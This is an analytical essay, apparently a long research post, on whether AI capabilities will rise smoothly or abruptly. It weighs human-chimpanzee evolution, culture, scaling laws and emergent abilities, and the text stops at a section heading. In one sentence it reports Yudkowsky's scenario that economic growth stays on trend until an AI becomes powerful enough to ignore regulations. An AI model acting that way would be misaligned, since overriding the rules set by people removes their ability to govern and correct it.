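- Training a human-level system would take about one gaming graphics chip, and less than a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022.
- Going from a system that first looks relevant to one far better than humans at nearly everything would take 0 to 30 person-years of research.
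- That step would last two years at most, and might happen within a single training run.

The gap is short because a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, whereas language models gain useful abilities early by imitating human text. The brain-like system would therefore be unimpressive for a long time. Byrnes thinks that by the time it understood the world as well as a person does, most of the difficult research would be over, and developers could make it larger, speed it up and copy it.

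The cortex proves that a better learning algorithm than today's is possible, at least in how little experience it needs. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, enough for a very complicated program. Chimpanzees also have a cortex with much the same layers. If its algorithm explains intelligence, they have it too, and something else must explain why they don't do science. Byrnes's case is therefore mainly about the gap between today's AI and brains in general, and would hold even if Yudkowsky were wrong about humans and chimpanzees.

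One commenter on Byrnes's post objects that weaker versions of the algorithm would come first. The commenter argues that developers would probably combine these with language models and run them in huge data centres long before anyone could get the same result from a gaming chip. The commenter adds that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet building good ones took many years.

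Byrnes answers that progress can be gradual only if something slow is holding it back, and he doesn't see what that would be. He also expects researchers to benefit from an overhang (a stock of resources that a new method can exploit at once), because some 100,000 neuroscience papers would suddenly make sense. The commenter suggests that early versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain, and that removing the waste would be the slow part. The commenter's view seems more likely than Byrnes's, because new technologies rarely work efficiently at first. But it depends on the early, wasteful versions being useful enough for people to notice and invest in them.

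### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's main answer to Yudkowsky is the selection-pressure argument, which he first made in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. In his summary, "chimps are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that could find food and mates and get along with their group, and being slightly better at engineering would not have helped them.

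Christiano argues that when a process selects for one trait, that trait changes gradually, but other traits can change very fast. Human technology advanced rapidly because evolution happened to produce brains that were good at it, without having selected for that ability. AI developers, in contrast, select for usefulness throughout. If general intelligence is useful, they will build crude forms of it as early as they can, and the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee will already be able to do much of a person's work.

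AI Impacts makes a similar reply. Evolution was selecting for the short-term ability to prosper, physically and socially. On that measure, it is unclear whether humans surpassed earlier hominins by more than those hominins surpassed other animals. If they did not, it should be possible to make something with a chimpanzee-sized brain that has human-like abilities at a somewhat lower level. The small-brained toolmaker *Homo floresiensis* suggests that this is realistic.

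According to this reply, humans did make a leap, but we can't infer from it that AI will make one too. If this is right, small design changes may still bring large gains in AI, but human evolution gives us no reason to expect developers to find such a change suddenly.

Christiano also sets a limit on how much anyone can learn from the human case. Let $p$ be the probability that evolution would produce such a leap just because it was selecting for other things, even if nothing were unusual about intelligence. Observing the leap can multiply the odds that intelligence is unusual by at most $1/p$. Someone who starts out 10% confident that it is unusual should end up at most 31% confident if $p$ is 25%, but could reach 92% if $p$ is 1%.

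Yudkowsky thinks theories that explain away awkward evidence often deserve a low prior probability, which here means a small $p$. Neither he nor Christiano gives a number. But nobody believes that natural selection was rewarding nuclear engineering, so Christiano's explanation is hardly contrived, and a $p$ as low as 1% is difficult to defend.

Yudkowsky's stronger reply is that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change turned a chimpanzee-like mind into one that could master almost any subject, and such changes exist whether or not anyone is looking for them. He also accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance. Showing that AI might develop differently from humans doesn't show that it will develop smoothly, and Yudkowsky thinks Christiano assumes smoothness where he lacks evidence.

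Yudkowsky is partly right on both points. The selection-pressure argument removes a reason to expect a leap but doesn't itself rule one out. He also concedes that progress in generality should look at least somewhat different when developers select for it, and that AI may well become general while still weaker than a human. He worries about what happens next, when the developers see an exciting result and give the system a hundred times as much computing power.

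Their forecasts are hard to test against each other. Christiano predicts that the world economy will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky doubts this, largely because he expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep useful AI out of the economy. He thinks growth could stay on its old trend until an AI becomes powerful enough to ignore the rules. Slow growth would therefore fit his view without showing that AI was about to improve suddenly.

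### Did evolution overlook culture?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Christiano's selection-pressure argument needed two claims to be true. The first is that some simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and the second is that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AI systems. He gave the first a probability of 50% and the second 30%.

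If the two answers are independent, the chance that both are yes is only 15%. A commenter asked why Ngo had nevertheless become only slightly more confident of a sudden leap. Ngo replied that the questions left out most of what matters and that he was unsure they were the right ones.

He considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability that it matters most |
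|---|---|
| Culture is not worth much until an animal is close to humans in other ways | 40% |
| Culture would have been useful earlier, but natural selection had trouble favouring it | 45% |
| The skills it requires are too complex to evolve without other skills first | 15% |

Only the explanation in the middle row supports Christiano. If culture is of little use below some level of ability, the jump comes from how minds work rather than from what evolution failed to select for, and AI might make a similar jump. Ngo supports this possibility with the finding that small gains in copying accuracy can make skills last much longer. If the necessary skills are complex, AI could also improve suddenly once it acquired the last of them.

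Natural selection might have had trouble producing culture, because a lone speaker has nobody to talk to, listeners risk being deceived, and those who teach others gain little for themselves. But many animals help one another despite similar obstacles, probably because such behaviour began among relatives, and Ngo suspects that culture could have started the same way.

In a simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, cumulative culture arose only under narrow conditions, which gives some support to the view that culture becomes beneficial only late. But chimpanzees have learned to open a puzzle box from a trained companion, which suggests that they already have at least some of the necessary ability. So both explanations may be partly right.

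Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, thought Ngo had asked the wrong question. Fairly simple changes that improved culture must have existed, because humans did evolve. Shah thought that what a process selects for matters, not how skilfully it selects. If developers always judged their systems by usefulness, the systems would gradually become more useful, even if the developers were as clumsy as evolution.

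Shah gives the example of someone who studies physics for years and then takes up abstract algebra. Their practice in mathematics helps them learn it very quickly, so a graph of their skill at algebra would show a sudden jump. But it would be odd to say that they had been overlooking algebra, since they had been trying to learn physics.

Ngo replied that culture eventually helped humans reproduce a great deal. We can therefore say either that evolution was not selecting for culture or that it was selecting badly for reproduction, because it cannot look ahead. Christiano had noticed this too. Shah accepted that the second description was not wrong but thought it useless for prediction, since people are far better than evolution at long-term planning.

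Shah and Ngo came closest to a clear disagreement over an imaginary experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought that progress would be much smoother than in human evolution, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt. Shah's condition matters because breeders could reward the right signs only if they knew which ones led to civilisation.

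### Would developers overlook something simple?

AI developers may not know what to reward either. Ngo points out that the field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. He doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help an ape.

He also questions whether developers select for usefulness throughout. They often train a system on tasks that are easy to measure, such as predicting text, and hope that wider abilities will follow. They resemble evolution in that respect, and usefulness could jump while performance on the training task improved smoothly. This is probably the best objection to Christiano's argument, but developers also test the finished systems and choose which methods to develop further, so usefulness still affects what they build next.

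Christiano's other reason for expecting smooth progress is that when many well-funded groups are competing, one of them will usually have taken the easy gains already. Yudkowsky replies that important inventions often come from a neglected part of a large field. The Wright brothers' aircraft did not come from mainstream transport spending, and nobody had built a slightly worse version of Bitcoin a year earlier.

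Byrnes adds the example of the wheeled suitcase, which could have appeared many years earlier than it did. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a valuable discovery can take a very long time, even if it looks simple in hindsight.

These examples show that competition doesn't guarantee smooth progress. But people chose them because they were surprising, so they don't show how often such surprises happen. Christiano himself thinks a very rapid advance would be likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds.

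AI Impacts also appeals to competition in its reply to the "brain scaling" argument for expecting outsized gains from more hardware. If adding hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. Evolution could not do the same with brains, because food and childbirth limit their size. So even if tripling the brain did produce the human mind, it doesn't follow that AI developers would still gain as much by tripling their hardware.

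AI Impacts says the argument would be more convincing if individual humans far outdid apes on particular mental tasks, if that advantage explained humans' success, and if brain size strongly affected ability. The evidence on all three is mixed. Children learn some rules much faster than chimpanzees, but toddlers did no better than chimpanzees on physical tasks. Among people, brain size and intelligence have a correlation of about 0.3, according to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Brain size would then account for only 9% of the variance in intelligence, and childhood nutrition may explain part of the link.

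A new algorithm combined with more hardware could still produce a leap. Yudkowsky imagines an incautious group that gets promising results from a new design and then runs it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. AI Impacts accepts that hardware could matter in this way if there were one simple algorithm to find. But it sees no strong reason to think intelligence is such an invention, and large jumps from simple inventions are rare.

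Ngo thinks such a leap could be larger if the discovery came late, when more computing power was available. This would be true only if the discovery's advantage grew with the size of the system. If the computing power developers use doubles every year, a method that halves the computation needed for any result is worth one year of progress, whether it arrives early or late.

### Culture as a gain that happens once

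Other critics deny that better brains were the main reason for humans' success. If humans succeeded mainly because large numbers of people shared what they knew, human success is much weaker evidence for the power of a better mind. Learning to accumulate knowledge may also be a one-time gain, and AI already has access to what humans have written down.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously and agrees that nobody should credit a single brain with the moon landing. But he thinks chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra even if they could pass on everything they knew. He also suspects that humans have barely begun to exploit shared knowledge. People have to teach each skill slowly, while AI systems could copy a skill perfectly to thousands of others.

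The gain from better sharing might still be much smaller than the gain from beginning to share at all. In Yudkowsky's example, going from no accumulation to 1% of what is possible could matter more than going from 1% to 99%. But he points out that the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than writing or speech, long after people had begun to share knowledge. He finds it hard to believe that humans have already passed every important threshold. His view is reasonable, but it rests on what AI systems could do that people cannot, so the comparison with apes no longer gives it much support.

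Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), explains why culture could have had such a sudden effect. An animal passes on its genes, but nearly everything it learned disappears when it dies. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments for each step of evolution. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what people learned, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does.

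On this account, the abilities of individual brains rose smoothly, and the leap came when most of what they learned was no longer lost. Pope thinks AI development has no similar waste to remove. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training billions of small ones and deleting what each has learned. Each new leading model also uses far more computing power than the last. He still thinks AI could advance very quickly, by doing AI research or gathering its own training data, but he expects the change to be less abrupt than the human one.

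If Pope is right, neither the main cause of the human leap nor its supposed counterpart in AI is what Yudkowsky's argument requires. That still leaves unexplained why only our ancestors began to accumulate so much knowledge. A modest improvement in memory, copying or communication may have taken them past the point at which culture could keep growing. That would be a small change with an enormous effect, as Yudkowsky says, but most of the effect took hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

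## What each account of human intelligence predicts for AI

The implications of the human jump in intelligence for AI depend on which account of the jump is true. Adding neurons, acquiring grammar and learning to copy skills have different counterparts in AI, and developers may already have exploited some of them.

### More neurons

If Herculano-Houzel is right, the step from ape to human was mostly an increase in scale. The obvious counterpart is a model with more parameters. Training a language model takes roughly

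$$C = 6ND$$

arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of words, or pieces of words, in the training data. Tripling $N$ triples the computation if the data stay the same. Developers usually enlarge the data as well, because a large model makes poor use of a small amount of text. If the data also triple, the computation rises ninefold.

The research group Epoch AI tracks how fast developers scale up. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If it grows by a factor of $g$ a year, an increase by a factor of $f$ takes

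$$12 \times \frac{\ln f}{\ln g}$$

months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six for the growth factor, so the results are:

| Growth per year | Time for a threefold rise | Time for a ninefold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 10 months | 19 months |
| 5 times | 8 months | 16 months |
| 6 times | 7 months | 15 months |

These rates may not last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the leading closed models have been limited since early 2025. It adds that the top developers have been increasing their share of the world's AI chips, which they cannot do indefinitely. Once their share stops rising, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's total, which roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, the two increases would take 12 and 24 months.

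If a threefold rise in scale was enough for the jump to human intelligence, AI could go through a similar rise in 8 to 16 months, whereas evolution took millions of years. The rise could also happen between one model and the next, if a developer trained the new model with ten times as much computation.

But the same arithmetic is a reason not to expect such a jump. Epoch AI estimates that training computation has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If parameters and data grew in proportion, models became about 100 times larger, which is more than four triplings. If every tripling brought a jump like the human one, there should have been four since 2020. AI has improved enormously in that time, but through a long series of models rather than in four jumps.

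The neuron account predicts that AI will improve smoothly as long as its scale grows smoothly, unless only one particular tripling matters because it crosses a threshold. Such a threshold is possible, but proponents would have to explain where it is, and they can't determine that from neuron counts.

The scale account also makes it unlikely that a small design change would cause a large jump, unless the change allows more scale with the same resources. The human brain holds 86 billion neurons because they are tightly packed, while a rodent brain of the same size would hold only 12 billion. A training method that got seven times as much from the same computation would equal about 14 months of growth in computation at the current rate. But primates had tightly packed brains for tens of millions of years before any of them did science.

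### Why neurons are not parameters

A parameter is more like a synapse than a neuron, and a cortical neuron has thousands of synapses. Doubling the neurons doubles the synapses if each neuron keeps the same number of connections, but quadruples them if each neuron connects to the same fraction of the others. Parameters quadruple in the same way when developers double the number of units in every layer of an ordinary artificial network.

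Humans seem to have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. That could correspond to a model with two or four times as many parameters. If training data grew in proportion, developers would need 4 or 16 times as much computation, an increase that takes about 10 or 21 months at the current rate of growth.

The absolute numbers are even harder to compare. In a 2023 interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion. Yet he thought a chatbot knew far more than any one person, which would mean that each connection in a chatbot holds more knowledge, on average, than one in a brain.

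Developers can enlarge a model without giving it more data, but humans have both larger brains than chimpanzees and longer childhoods in which to learn. Some of what looks like an effect of brain size may therefore be an effect of learning for longer. The tripling example shows how quickly developers can multiply the size of a model, but not what they would gain by doing so.

### More capacity

According to Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory, a smooth increase in capacity can produce new abilities. Suppose a learner's capacity gradually rises from three items to six. If we test the learner only on the pattern ABBA, it fails until its capacity reaches four and then succeeds, so its test score jumps even though its capacity grew gradually.

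Counting all the patterns gives a smoother picture. Items can be the same as or different from one another in a limited number of ways:

| Items held in mind | Possible patterns |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 52 |
| 6 | 203 |

ABAB and ABBA are two of the 15 patterns for four items. A modest increase in capacity, from three items to six, multiplies the number of patterns by about 40, but this growth is spread over three steps, each of which multiplies the number by only three or four.

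A broad measure of ability could still jump if many skills had the same threshold. For example, a system that cannot check whether each step of an argument follows from the earlier ones will be unreliable at mathematics, programming and law. If a little more capacity let it make these checks, it could improve at all three almost at once.

It is unclear which quantity in an AI system corresponds to human capacity. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that models can already hold hundreds of pages of text in view at once, far more than any person can. If that is the right measure, AI passed the human level some time ago, and there is no reason to expect another jump from passing it. If capacity instead means the number of relations a system can combine at once, AI may still have a threshold ahead. Researchers could look for one by increasing the number of relations the solver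 has to combine while keeping problems the same length. If scores dropped suddenly at some number of relations, that would suggest a limit that a larger model might suddenly overcome.

Differences between people may also suggest that small changes can have large effects. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* cites Albert Einstein, who in 1905 introduced special relativity, proposed that light comes in quanta and explained Brownian motion while working at a patent office. His brain presumably didn't use three times as much computation as an ordinary physicist's. If a slight difference between brains had such a large effect, a slight change to an AI system might too.

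One commenter objects that evolution never selected for skill at abstract physics, so an unusual brain could easily be much better at it than the average one. AI developers do select for abstract reasoning, and may already have found most of the easy improvements. Another commenter argues that being slightly more insightful than everyone else is enough to make a discovery first. Einstein's achievements may therefore exaggerate how much better his mind was.

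Both objections weaken the case for a sudden gain in ability, but the point about being first also suggests how a small gain could have sudden effects. An AI slightly better than every human researcher might solve many problems that none of them had been able to solve.

### Language

Chomsky's account predicts the most abrupt jump. If Merge has no halfway version, making a system larger would bring limited gains until the system acquired Merge. It could then combine ideas without limit. Because Merge is so simple, the necessary change in design might be small.

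But today's language models already write and interpret sentences that contain other sentences. So they have either Merge or something with much the same function, and they acquired it by training on text. If language was the decisive difference between humans and apes, AI has already made the jump that separated them. Further gains would come from using that ability better, and the account gives no reason to expect them to be abrupt.

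A follower of Chomsky could answer that the models only imitate the products of Merge. Researchers could test this by training a model on sentences nested up to three levels deep, then giving it sentences with up to ten levels. They would need to use invented words, so that familiar phrases didn't help, and let the model write down intermediate steps, so that it didn't fail merely for lack of memory. A model with the general rule should do almost as well on the deeper sentences, while one that relies on familiar patterns should do increasingly badly beyond three levels.

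Even a clear failure would not show that lacking Merge was limiting the model's reasoning. To test this, researchers would have to find a design change that fixed the failure and see whether the model also became much better at unrelated tasks, such as planning. If only its grammar improved, Merge would not be the key to general intelligence in AI, even if it was in humans.

Penn and colleagues' theory that only humans reason about abstract roles allows a similar test. A model that reasons this way should be able to learn a relation in one subject and use it in another where all the objects and words are new. If small models can do this a little and larger ones do it better, the small models probably aren't missing a component.

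### Why the cultural jump may happen only once

If the cultural account is right, knowledge could not accumulate until our ancestors became good students. They had to do so while there was still little to learn, when being a good student brought little benefit.

This problem never arose for language models. Their developers had a huge stock of human writing from the start and could favour designs that learned well from it, which fits Christiano's selection-pressure argument. Later models can use that writing better, but access to it could only be new once. AI therefore had its counterpart of the cultural jump when models were too weak to learn much from the writing, and the benefits have come gradually since.

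AI development does waste some learning, because developers usually train each new leading model from scratch, but Pope thinks this waste is too small to matter much. Suppose that each model uses five times as much computation as the one before. All the earlier models together then used

$$\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{25} + \frac{1}{125} + \cdots = \frac{1}{4}$$

as much as the newest one. Reusing all of that computation perfectly would add 25%, or less than two months of growth at the current rate. By contrast, training computation would take about seven years to grow 100,000-fold, which is the speed-up that Pope attributes to human culture.

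Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, makes a broader version of the argument. Humans went from no symbolic language to having one, and from no technology that improved over generations to a great deal of it. Vinding calls these zero-to-one differences and thinks nobody can repeat them. An AI may improve our theories of physics, but it cannot take the world from no physics to some physics, because people have already done that.

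This is a good reason to doubt that the gap between AI and humans will be exactly like the gap between humans and chimpanzees. But it doesn't limit the size of later gains. Someone in 1500 could have correctly said that humans had already gone from no medicine to some medicine, and that further improvements would be merely quantitative. Those improvements included vaccines and antibiotics.

Jan Kulveit's *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* challenges the history behind Pope's argument. Animals already pass on information without genes, for example when the young imitate their elders or when beavers inherit a dam. Kulveit also cites evidence that about 10% of neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex respond both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. If animals could pass on what they learned so well, it is odd that evolution left so large a benefit unused.

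Kulveit suggests that what was missing may instead have been something worth passing on. In a hypothetical example, a creature that repeats exactly the right 128 bits gains a 50% advantage in survival and reproduction. Creatures may be able to copy 128 bits long before one of them happens on the right string, because there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible strings of that length. The ability to copy brings no advantage until the right string is found, and then the advantage is immediate.

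On this view, culture is its own search process, which takes off once each idea produces more than one copy on average. It can then find further advantages, such as fire and trade. If AI systems started a similar process among themselves, progress could be abrupt even though they already have all our books.

Kulveit shows that a cultural explanation need not imply smooth progress in AI. But the example of the 128 bits doesn't make an abrupt jump likely, because real techniques usually work a little even when copied imperfectly. The argument from monkey neurons is also weak, because a neuron that responds to another animal's action doesn't show that the monkey can learn the action. Chimpanzees got only 10% of the social learning tasks right in Herrmann and colleagues' tests, which suggests that poor copying was a real obstacle for apes.

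### Copying what another AI has learned

AI systems may also gain a way of sharing knowledge that people have never had. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains that thousands of identical copies of a model can each study different data and then average the changes to their parameters. If $m$ copies start with the same parameters $w$, and copy $i$ wants to change them by $\Delta_i$, every copy can adopt

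$$w + \frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \cdots + \Delta_m}{m}.$$

Each copy then has some of what all the others learned. This works because a given parameter does the same job in every copy. The synapses in two human brains don't match up this way, so a teacher has to describe or demonstrate a skill, and the student has to learn it from that.

Digital links carry information far faster than speech. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019) that speech carries about 39 bits of information a second. A model with a trillion parameters of eight bits each contains eight trillion bits. A person would need about 6,500 years to recite them at that rate, while a fast data-centre link carrying 100 billion bits a second could send them in 80 seconds. Most of those bits would not be new knowledge, so the comparison exaggerates AI's advantage, but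 the advantage would still be large.

Developers already use this method during training, when many chips process different parts of the data and combine their results. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than one person. Models do not yet learn this way from their work after release. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, whatever a model learns in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends.

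In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, doubts that it is enough for models to leave notes for one another. He imagines a series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once and writes down advice for the next. However long the series, no student will play well at the first attempt, because the skill has to build up in one brain. Patel thinks many jobs are like this, and that models will need continual learning, the ability to keep changing their own parameters as they work.

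A simple model shows what sharing could add. Suppose that a job involves many separate lessons, and that one copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of encountering any particular lesson in a week. If $m$ copies pool everything they learn, the share of lessons they know after a week is

$$1 - 0.999^m.$$

A thousand copies would together learn 63% of the lessons, which would take a single copy about 19 years. A second thousand would raise the share only to 86%, because they would mostly meet lessons the others already knew. Adding copies would keep helping for longer in jobs with many rare problems.

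A feedback loop between companies and their users could also turn one company's small lead into a large one. Patel expects that the best model would attract the most demanding work, learn the most from it and get further ahead.

But sharing after release faces practical obstacles. Patel acknowledges that merging what many separately updated copies have learned may be harder than updating one user's copy. A model that trains on its own conclusions could also make its mistakes permanent and then build on them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that in June 2025 Patel did not expect a solution to continual learning within the next few years, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic that August.

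Even a complete solution to continual learning would not exactly repeat the human jump, because developers can already collect records of how people use a model and train the next one on them. Lessons from experience therefore don't disappear as they did when an ape died. Continual learning would shorten the delay between experience and learning from months to days and preserve more detail. That could greatly speed up progress, and it might require only a modest change in design. Whether the change would be abrupt depends on how well the first version worked. If early versions merged lessons poorly and then improved, the gains would arrive gradually.

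### Specialised circuits

If humans owe their abilities to particular circuits, an AI system could be large and trained on a lot of text but still lack an essential circuit. Adding it could suddenly improve the system's performance across many subjects. A change that looks small, like the single altered base in ARHGAP11B, might be enough if the rest of the system was ready to use it.

Several prominent researchers think today's models lack something essential. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Sutton also thinks researchers can fix "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old skills as it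 learns new ones.

These are informed opinions, but a weakness doesn't prove that a component is missing, because a larger model with the same design might overcome it. A better test is to train two models with the same data and computation, include the proposed component in only one, and repeat the comparison at several sizes. If the component is essential, the model that has it should do much better in many unrelated subjects, and enlarging the other model should not close the gap. If a modest increase in size does close it, the component only saves computation.

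A design change that saves computation can still be valuable, but the savings would have to be huge to count as a large jump by AI Impacts' definition. At fivefold growth a year, a change that made computation 100 times as effective would equal just under three years of progress. AI Impacts requires ten years of progress for even a moderate discontinuity, so the change would have to make computation $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, times as effective. This applies only to progress in effective compute. A smaller change could still produce a larger jump in usefulness if it carried AI past a threshold that mattered to users.

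Laland and Seed's view that many human abilities reinforce one another also allows for a missing piece. Suppose overall performance is the product of five abilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If four are at 1 and one is at 0.1, performance is 0.1, and raising the weak one to 1 multiplies performance by ten. If all five are at 0.6, performance is about 0.08, but raising any one of them to 1 increases performance by only two thirds. So a small design change can cause a large jump in performance if AI has one serious weakness, but probably not if it has several moderate ones.

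### The accounts compared

The table gives what each account implies for AI from now on, if it is the main explanation of human intelligence.

| Account | Smooth or abrupt gains? | Could a small design change bring a large jump? |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons | Smooth if scale grows smoothly, unless there is a threshold | Only by making scale much cheaper |
| More capacity | Abrupt for single abilities, but smooth overall unless many share a threshold | Yes, if it raises capacity past a shared threshold |
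| Language | Smooth if models already have the key operation, abrupt if they lack it | Only if they lack it |
| Culture, through human writing | Smooth, because models already have access to it | Unlikely, because first access cannot happen again |
| Culture, through sharing between AI systems | Possibly abrupt, if sharing works well from the start | Yes, if it lets models learn continually and pool the results |
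| Specialised circuits | Abrupt if an essential component is missing, otherwise smooth | Yes, if the rest of the system is ready to use it |
| A combination of abilities | Abrupt if one weakness holds back the rest, otherwise smooth | Yes, if it fixes that weakness |

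## Whether larger AI models gain abilities smoothly or abruptly

Most accounts of human intelligence imply that AI will improve smoothly as its scale grows smoothly, unless it crosses some threshold. Developers have enlarged language models enough to test this, and the result depends on the measure. Models improve smoothly at predicting text, but sometimes one model almost always fails at a particular task and the next almost always succeeds.

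### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it assigns probability $q$ to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is $-\ln q$. The model's loss is the average over a long text, and lower is better. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that loss follows a power law in each of three resources:

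$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}, \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{\alpha_C}.$$

As before, $N$, $D$ and $C$ are parameters, training data and training computation, and the other symbols are constants. Each formula assumes that the other resources do not limit the model's performance. The exponents are small. The exponent for computation is about 0.05, so ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89. Some of these trends held while the resource grew by a factor of more than ten million.

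A pure power law implies that loss would eventually approach zero, but nobody can predict text perfectly. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula with a floor:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The floor $E$ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, which *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes as the entropy of natural text. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, as *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains, and the third is the error from having too little data. Kaplan's results had suggested spending most extra computation on bigger models, but Hoffmann's group found that developers should increase parameters and data about equally. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of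 data, beat a model four times as large that was trained with about the same computation on much less text.

Hoffmann's group put $E$ at 1.69, $A$ at 406.4, $B$ at 410.7, $\alpha$ at 0.34 and $\beta$ at 0.28. With these values, tripling both Chinchilla's parameters and its data, which takes nine times the computation, lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.87 and raises the typical probability of the right token from about 14% to about 15%. A threefold increase in size, like the one between chimpanzee and human brains, therefore makes a very small difference on this measure. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and found that the published constants fitted poorly, but that the same formula with different constants fitted well.

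Recent work mostly supports the general pattern. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that standard language models still follow approximate power laws, and compares a newer kind of model against them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses the diminishing returns, since large multiples of computation may reduce loss only slightly.

The cause of the pattern is less clear. One idea is that models inherit it from language, where word frequencies also follow a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tested this with small models that learned to predict random walks around a network of 8,000 points. Neither the walks nor the network contained a power law, yet the loss followed one. The squared error of the power-law fit was about a seventh of that of the best exponential curve for the effect of model size, and about a twenty-fourth for the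 effect of data. The paper also finds that Hoffmann's formula often fits significantly worse than other methods, so its constants are best treated as rough summaries.

Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide abrupt changes in particular skills. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on adding numbers correctly. If a model suddenly learned addition and its loss on those tokens fell from 3 to zero, its overall loss would fall by only 0.0003, which is too little to notice on a graph.

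### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abrupt gains in ability in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to random guessing up to some critical scale, then rises well above chance. Simple extrapolation from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

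"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives the example of a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply only at 68 billion parameters, so the number of parameters alone did not determine when the ability appeared.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. If an answer earns a point only when every digit is right, a model that gets most digits right scores the same as one that gets none. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the measured improvement was gradual. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92%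 of the apparent emergent abilities involved one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

This effect can be strong. For example, if a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, and gets each one right with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^{50}$.

| Errors per 100 steps | Reliability of each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 95% | 7.7% |
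| 2.5 | 97.5% | 28.2% |
| 1.25 | 98.75% | 53.3% |
| 1 | 99% | 60.5% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% takes the model from almost certain failure to a success rate of about 60%. If its error rate per step halved every year, its success rate on the whole task would rise from 0.5% to over 50% in three years, even though the model itself improved steadily. A small test would make the change look even sharper, because a model with a 0.5% success rate has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 20 such tasks.

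This explains many jumps, but they can still matter. A program that is 90% correct but does not run is of little use to someone who wants a working one. If only completing the whole task matters, the all-or-nothing score is the right one, and the jump in usefulness is real.

The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects its mistakes. A model that gets 90% of steps right at first, then notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, ends up with 99% of steps right. Learning to check its own work could raise its success on the whole task from 0.5% to about 60%, even if its first attempt at each step was no better. If a model acquired this ability suddenly, its success at many long tasks would jump at the same time, even under more lenient scoring.

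### Thresholds in the loss

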